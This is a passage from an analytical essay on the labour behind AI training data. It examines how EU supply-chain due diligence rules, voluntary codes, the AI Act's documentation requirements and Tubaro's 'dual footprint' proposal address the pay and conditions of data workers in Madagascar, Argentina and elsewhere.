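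The new limits on questioning suppliers may do even more to weaken the directive in AI supply chains. A company must first work out where serious harm is most likely, using information it can reasonably obtain, generally without asking its business partners. It then examines the riskiest areas in depth, but even at that stage it may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably find the information elsewhere. These limits spare small suppliers many questionnaires. But impersonation depends on the customer not asking, and a retailer that relied on the camera company's publicity would read about an automatic system and might never reach the stage of asking who watches the footage.

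The amendment also restricts how governments can adapt the rules to AI. They may regulate "specific products, services or situations", which might include data labelling, but may not write their own version of the core duties for an entire sector. The thresholds are not among the provisions that governments cannot change, so France may be able to extend the standard duties to smaller AI companies. By July 2031 the European Commission must report on whether to revise the thresholds and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach.

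### Voluntary codes and the business case

Voluntary codes have advantages over a law that will not apply until 2029. A start-up with 50 employees can sign one today, and a code can cover everyday problems, such as unclear instructions, that no court would regard as serious harm. Appen, an Australian platform with more than a million workers in 170 countries, has promised to pay at least the minimum wage and to respect workers' privacy. The German platforms' code also commits them to clear tasks and constructive feedback. The Partnership on AI, an American non-profit organisation, has five principles for AI producers that buy data work. DeepMind says on its website that it has adopted them.

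Miceli and colleagues give these codes some credit, but consider them light, seldom assessed and limited to few workers. Appen's web page, for example, has little detail on how the company puts its promises into practice. Most of the workers covered use marketplace platforms, so the codes mostly do not cover outsourcing companies and deep labour. The Partnership on AI's principles could cover more workers, because a buyer can apply them to any supplier. But workers cannot enforce the principles in court if their client ignores them. Codes can still be useful alongside the law, because under the amended directive companies may use industry initiatives to identify risks, though taking part does not protect them from liability.

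A company might also treat data workers better out of self-interest. People who understand a task make fewer mistakes, and people who earn enough have a reason to stay and improve. The fieldwork offers some support for this. Most of the French workers, who earn little and work alone, did not want to spend time learning or sharing what they knew. European AI companies cite the quality of the work to justify their steadier contracts with Malagasy suppliers. A stable workplace also makes it easier to cooperate and take on complex tasks. Miceli and colleagues paid Prolific users 15.58 euros an hour to answer their questionnaire, well above the platform's recommended rate, partly to avoid biased results.

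Better working conditions probably pay for themselves on some tasks but not on others. Workers who check transcripts or watch cameras have to be accurate, so the client benefits from training and keeping them. A client that needs recordings of thousands of different voices gains little from treating any one speaker well. To test this, someone would have to raise pay for some workers and compare any improvement in the data with the extra cost. If better conditions did pay for themselves, due diligence would cost companies less than they fear, which would weaken the main objection to making it compulsory.

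### Would the work move elsewhere?

Data work is easy to relocate. In *Q&A*, a 2025 interview with Context, Mark Graham explains how this discourages workers and governments from asking for more. Graham directs Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute that assesses working conditions on digital platforms. When workers unionise, the lead firm may decide they are not worth the trouble and send the tasks to another country. A politician in the Philippines who wants to improve these jobs also has to worry about losing them. Graham concludes that regulation has more potential when it targets the buyers.

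Duties on the buyer avoid much of this problem. If the camera company replaced its Malagasy supplier with one in Cairo, the retailer's duty would cover the new supplier on the same terms. By contrast, the camera company could escape a higher minimum wage in Madagascar by switching suppliers.

But the buyer can still reduce or end its orders. Under the amended EU directive, a company must first try to prevent or correct the harm, and may suspend a supplier only as a last resort. It does not have to suspend if doing so would clearly cause more damage than the original problem. However, it can still let a contract expire, or choose a large supplier with its own compliance department over a small company in Antananarivo. The French law also gives buyers a reason to change suppliers often, because it covers only established relationships and they may owe less to newer suppliers. Frequent changes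 would take away the stability that makes the Malagasy jobs better than marketplace work.

The law will not cover buyers that are too small or sell too little in Europe. Graham nevertheless called the EU directive the "last best hope" for decent standards in these supply chains, because he thought neither the United States nor China would impose them and no other market was large enough to. He also expected large American technology companies to resist. The interview took place before the EU raised the directive's thresholds and removed its liability rules. The largest American companies earn enough in Europe to remain covered, so part of Graham's reasoning still holds, but their suppliers' workers have lost an EU-wide right to sue.

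Tubaro and colleagues recommend a mix of policies that depends less on any single law, so the weakening of the directive harms it less. However, governments in countries such as Madagascar would have to introduce some of the measures, and these countries would lose the most if the work moved elsewhere.

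## The AI Act and the disclosure of data labour

The EU also regulates AI companies directly, including small ones, through the AI Act of 2024. Because the Act is a regulation rather than a directive, it applies without being transposed into national law. In the EnCOre report, Miceli and colleagues objected that the Act does not hold AI producers accountable for the social conditions in which people label, annotate and filter data for them. The Act's text largely supports this objection, although it contains more about labelling than the criticism suggests.

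### Labelling as a matter of data quality

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as credit-scoring software. The provider is usually the lead firm. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, lists annotation, labelling, cleaning and enrichment among the operations a provider must manage properly. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but "people" here means those the system makes decisions about, not the workers who prepare the data.

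The provider must record all this in technical documentation for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this documentation includes, where relevant, "datasheets" that describe where the data came from, how the provider obtained them and how they were labelled. An inspector could therefore learn how labellers decided whether a payslip was genuine, but not who they were or what they earned.

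A duty to avoid errors might still help workers indirectly. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% of American data workers said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. A provider that needs accurate labels has a reason to change that. But it can also give each item to several people and refuse to pay for answers that disagree with the majority. A stricter quality standard could therefore hurt workers like N in Spain, who already loses pay when platforms reject her work.

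The Act does protect workers managed by AI. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, or that monitors and evaluates them at work. A marketplace that uses such software to rank data workers might have duties towards them, but the lead firm that buys their labels would not.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

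Providers write the summary on a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Commissioned data labour appears only in a residual section on "other sources", which mentions "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human feedback for reinforcement learning. The provider ticks a box and adds a written description. If it bought a finished dataset from a data company instead, it may report the purchase under private datasets, where it has to name only datasets that are already publicly known.

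The Commission designed the summary for copyright holders, people whose personal data a model learned from, companies that build on models, researchers and competitors. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) likewise describes its purpose mainly in terms of intellectual property and data protection. A worker who sold selfies for a face recognition dataset might use the summary to defend their privacy, but would not learn from it who profited from the pictures.

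The summary also covers only training, so data from a model's later operation count only if the model learns from them. This leaves out much verification and nearly all impersonation. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to tell customers when people are doing a supposed AI system's work.

Authorities can learn somewhat more than the public. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a *Model Documentation Form*, in which providers describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The recommended 300 words must also cover how the provider obtained and selected the data. Authorities see the answer only if the EU's AI Office requests it, and must keep it confidential. The form also has an entry for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, because Annex XI of the AI Act includes energy consumption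 in what providers must document, but there is no equivalent figure for labour.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the labelling rule. It removed a paragraph of Article 10 on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the article now refers to a new Article 4a. These changes, which widen the legal basis for such bias checks according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), do not concern working conditions.

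The main change is a delay to most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers now have until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duties themselves are the same. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The office can therefore already ask a chatbot developer how it had its data annotated, but the maker of a credit-scoring system does not have to document its labelling procedures until December 2027.

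### The dual footprint

The energy figure covers a small part of what Tubaro calls AI's "dual footprint", its total impact on the natural and social surroundings that supply its resources. Ecologists developed footprints in the 1990s to add up the resources a population uses, and later researchers applied the idea to labour. Moana Simas and colleagues, for example, traced "bad labour", such as insecure or dangerous work, through international trade. They found that more than half of the bad labour behind richer regions' consumption took place in poorer regions.

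Tubaro maps who bears the costs of AI, and where. No one can yet calculate a total because official statistics do not define AI or data work well enough to measure trade in them. The analysis draws on published research, official data and years of fieldwork. It follows the "value chain", a term Tubaro prefers to "supply chain" because it also covers how each step adds value.

Argentina supplies the United States with lithium and data work. It has about 20% of the world's lithium resources and is the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States, where it is used in batteries. Economic instability has discouraged investors from building processing plants, so the country mostly exports raw material. It had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. Many of its data workers are graduates in their twenties and thirties. Tubaro also recognises benefits, including new infrastructure and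 access to hard currency.

Madagascar's minerals and data work go to different countries. A Japanese and a South Korean company own the Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine, one of the largest foreign investments in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2023, Japan, South Korea and other East Asian countries bought about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. In 2021, mining made up 32.2% of the country's exports but only 1.07% of government revenue. The data work goes mainly to France, the former colonial power, whose language Madagascar shares and whose legal institutions are similar. Three quarters of the data workers have degrees, but some middle-management posts go to contractors in North Africa. Many workers hope to emigrate or find better work nearby, but both are difficult.

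Tubaro argues that distance makes the harms of both mining and data work easy for foreign buyers to overlook. The comparison is useful, but responsibility is harder to assign for the minerals. Lithium, nickel and cobalt also go into cars and many other goods, so a mine would keep operating without AI, whereas a French start-up that hires people in Antananarivo to label its images has created the demand for that work.

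### How families and employers subsidise AI

Data work often pays too little to cover housing, healthcare and old age, so the industry relies on workers' parents in Antananarivo and their main employers in Argentina to make up the difference. Tubaro concludes that the industry is unsustainable in the sense that it does not pay for the conditions it depends on.

Whether this is a subsidy depends on what would happen without the platform work. Parents in Antananarivo who house an employed daughter are paying for something a living wage would cover. But if she would otherwise be unemployed, the job reduces what they spend to support her. An Argentine employer would probably pay the same social contributions whether or not an employee labelled images in the evening. The platform benefits from those contributions without adding to them. Tubaro's argument is therefore stronger as an account of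 how platforms depend on families and other employers than as a measure of what that support costs. If secure jobs in Argentina became scarcer, platforms might have to pay more, or workers might have even less choice about taking the work.

The word "subsidy" fits the evidence from the United States better. A quarter of the 160 data workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Their median pay was 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or 22,620 dollars a year. Eligibility for this help depends on income, so low wages can directly increase what taxpayers pay. A union survey of this size cannot establish the national rate, but it suggests that some of the costs of cheap data work fall in the United States.

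### Reporting labour alongside emissions

Some computer scientists already report the carbon emissions from training their models, and free software helps them calculate the figures. Tubaro proposes to extend this practice to other environmental impacts and to data labour. Researchers would state at least how many workers they used, where those workers were, what instructions they received and how much they earned. If exact figures were unavailable, researchers could give a description in words instead. The proposal covers researchers who use AI as a tool as well as those who build it.

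| | High-risk systems: technical documentation | General-purpose models: public summary | General-purpose models: confidential form | Tubaro's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Procedures | Description in words | Methods and resources | Instructions to workers |
| Number and location of workers | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Pay | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes |
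| Environmental cost | Computing resources | Not required | Training energy | Emissions and other impacts |
| Readers | Authorities | Public | Authorities, on request | Readers of the research |

An entry might look like this one, which is invented:

> **Data labour (invented example).** Twelve employees of a company in Antananarivo outlined the products in 60,000 photographs between March and May 2026. The research team paid the company 0.15 euros per photograph. According to the company, the employees earned an average of 110 euros a month, including bonuses. They followed the eight-page guide in the appendix. People on a marketplace platform then checked 6,000 of the outlines. The team paid the platform 0.04 euros per check but does not know how many people did this work, where they live or how much they received.

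A reader could work out that the team paid the company 9,000 euros, of which 3,960 euros (44%) reached the twelve employees. The rest had to cover rent, equipment and managers as well as any profit, so the figure alone does not prove that the company treated its employees unfairly. But with a few dozen such entries, researchers could compare how much of the price each supplier passed on to its workers. The guide would help other scientists judge the quality of the labels. Even the admission about the platform is useful, because a reviewer could ask why the team didn't find out.

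Subcontracting could make the entry wrong even if no one on the team lies. Tubaro describes workers in Madagascar who informally share their tasks with family and friends, so the twelve employees might be twenty people. Large suppliers such as Telus and Appen also recruit through other platforms and agencies. A team that uses a ready-made model knows even less, because it would have to rely on the developer's public summary, which does not have to include any of the facts Tubaro wants.

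The workers could correct such mistakes, but many have signed secrecy agreements. Miceli and colleagues found these agreements throughout the outsourcing companies they studied, and focus group participants said that platforms use them too. In 2023, Telus dismissed a worker for allegedly breaking his agreement after he spoke in the German parliament about his job. Other workers do not know who their client is, so they might read an account of their own work and not recognise it.

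Publishing an entry is also voluntary, so the teams that pay well are the most likely to do it. Conferences and journals could make disclosure a condition of publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already requires researchers to state in a checklist whether their paper includes the instructions given to any crowdworkers and what they were paid, though researchers may answer no.

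A rule of this kind would not cover companies that do not publish their methods. The EU's public summary is a better way to reach them, because a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The summary's template already has optional comment boxes where providers can describe their data labour, and the European Commission can revise the template without amending the Act.

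A compulsory section on pay would probably meet two objections. The Act requires a summary of training *content*, and companies could argue that wages are not content. They could also claim that details of their workforce reveal how they curate data, which the Commission has tried to keep confidential. The second objection seems easier to answer, because broad pay ranges for each country would reveal little. Even if the section were adopted, the AI Office would mostly check whether the provider had completed the form properly, and would be unlikely to verify what data workers in Antananarivo are paid.

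### Where Tubaro stands among advocates of fair AI

Tubaro argues that current AI ethics largely disregards underpaid data workers and the environmental damage caused by technology. She cites a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which compared 84 sets of guidelines. That review is weak evidence about guidelines in 2025, and the Partnership on AI has since published principles for companies that buy data work. The AI Act supports her criticism better, because its detailed rules on bias and data quality leave out the people who produce the data.

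Fairness researchers raised the question of pay before Tubaro did. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and co-authors proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, describing its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. One of the several dozen questions it would answer is who collected the data and how much they were paid. *TechOps* (2025), which offers documentation templates for the AI Act, lists this work among its forerunners. The Act adopted the word "datasheets" but not the question about pay.

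Gebru and co-authors wrote mainly for people who create datasets or choose between them. Better documentation would help both groups avoid unsuitable or biased data. Like theirs, Tubaro's proposal covers pay, but it adds environmental impact and the workers' location, and also applies to researchers who never build a dataset. Its main purpose is to show who bears the burdens of AI.

Gebru later placed more emphasis on workers' own power. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru argued that AI ethics should prioritise support for worker organising across borders. Miceli later led the EnCOre report with Tubaro and Casilli, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, co-published it. Tubaro has thus helped bring data workers together, but "The dual footprint" recommends action mainly by researchers, governments and lead firms.

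The Communications Workers of America want AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise and bargain collectively without fear of breaking secrecy agreements. Like Tubaro and colleagues, they want data work to be recognised as skilled. They focus more on conditions inside the United States, where two thirds of their respondents spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks and only 30% are paid for this time. They also argue that rushed and poorly trained workers make AI systems less safe, which may persuade customers who care little about wages.

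Unlike disclosure, bargaining can raise pay directly, but it is hardest for people who work alone at home and do not know who their client is. They could learn from published entries which company to approach. If secrecy agreements ended, workers could also say publicly when a company's account of their pay was false.
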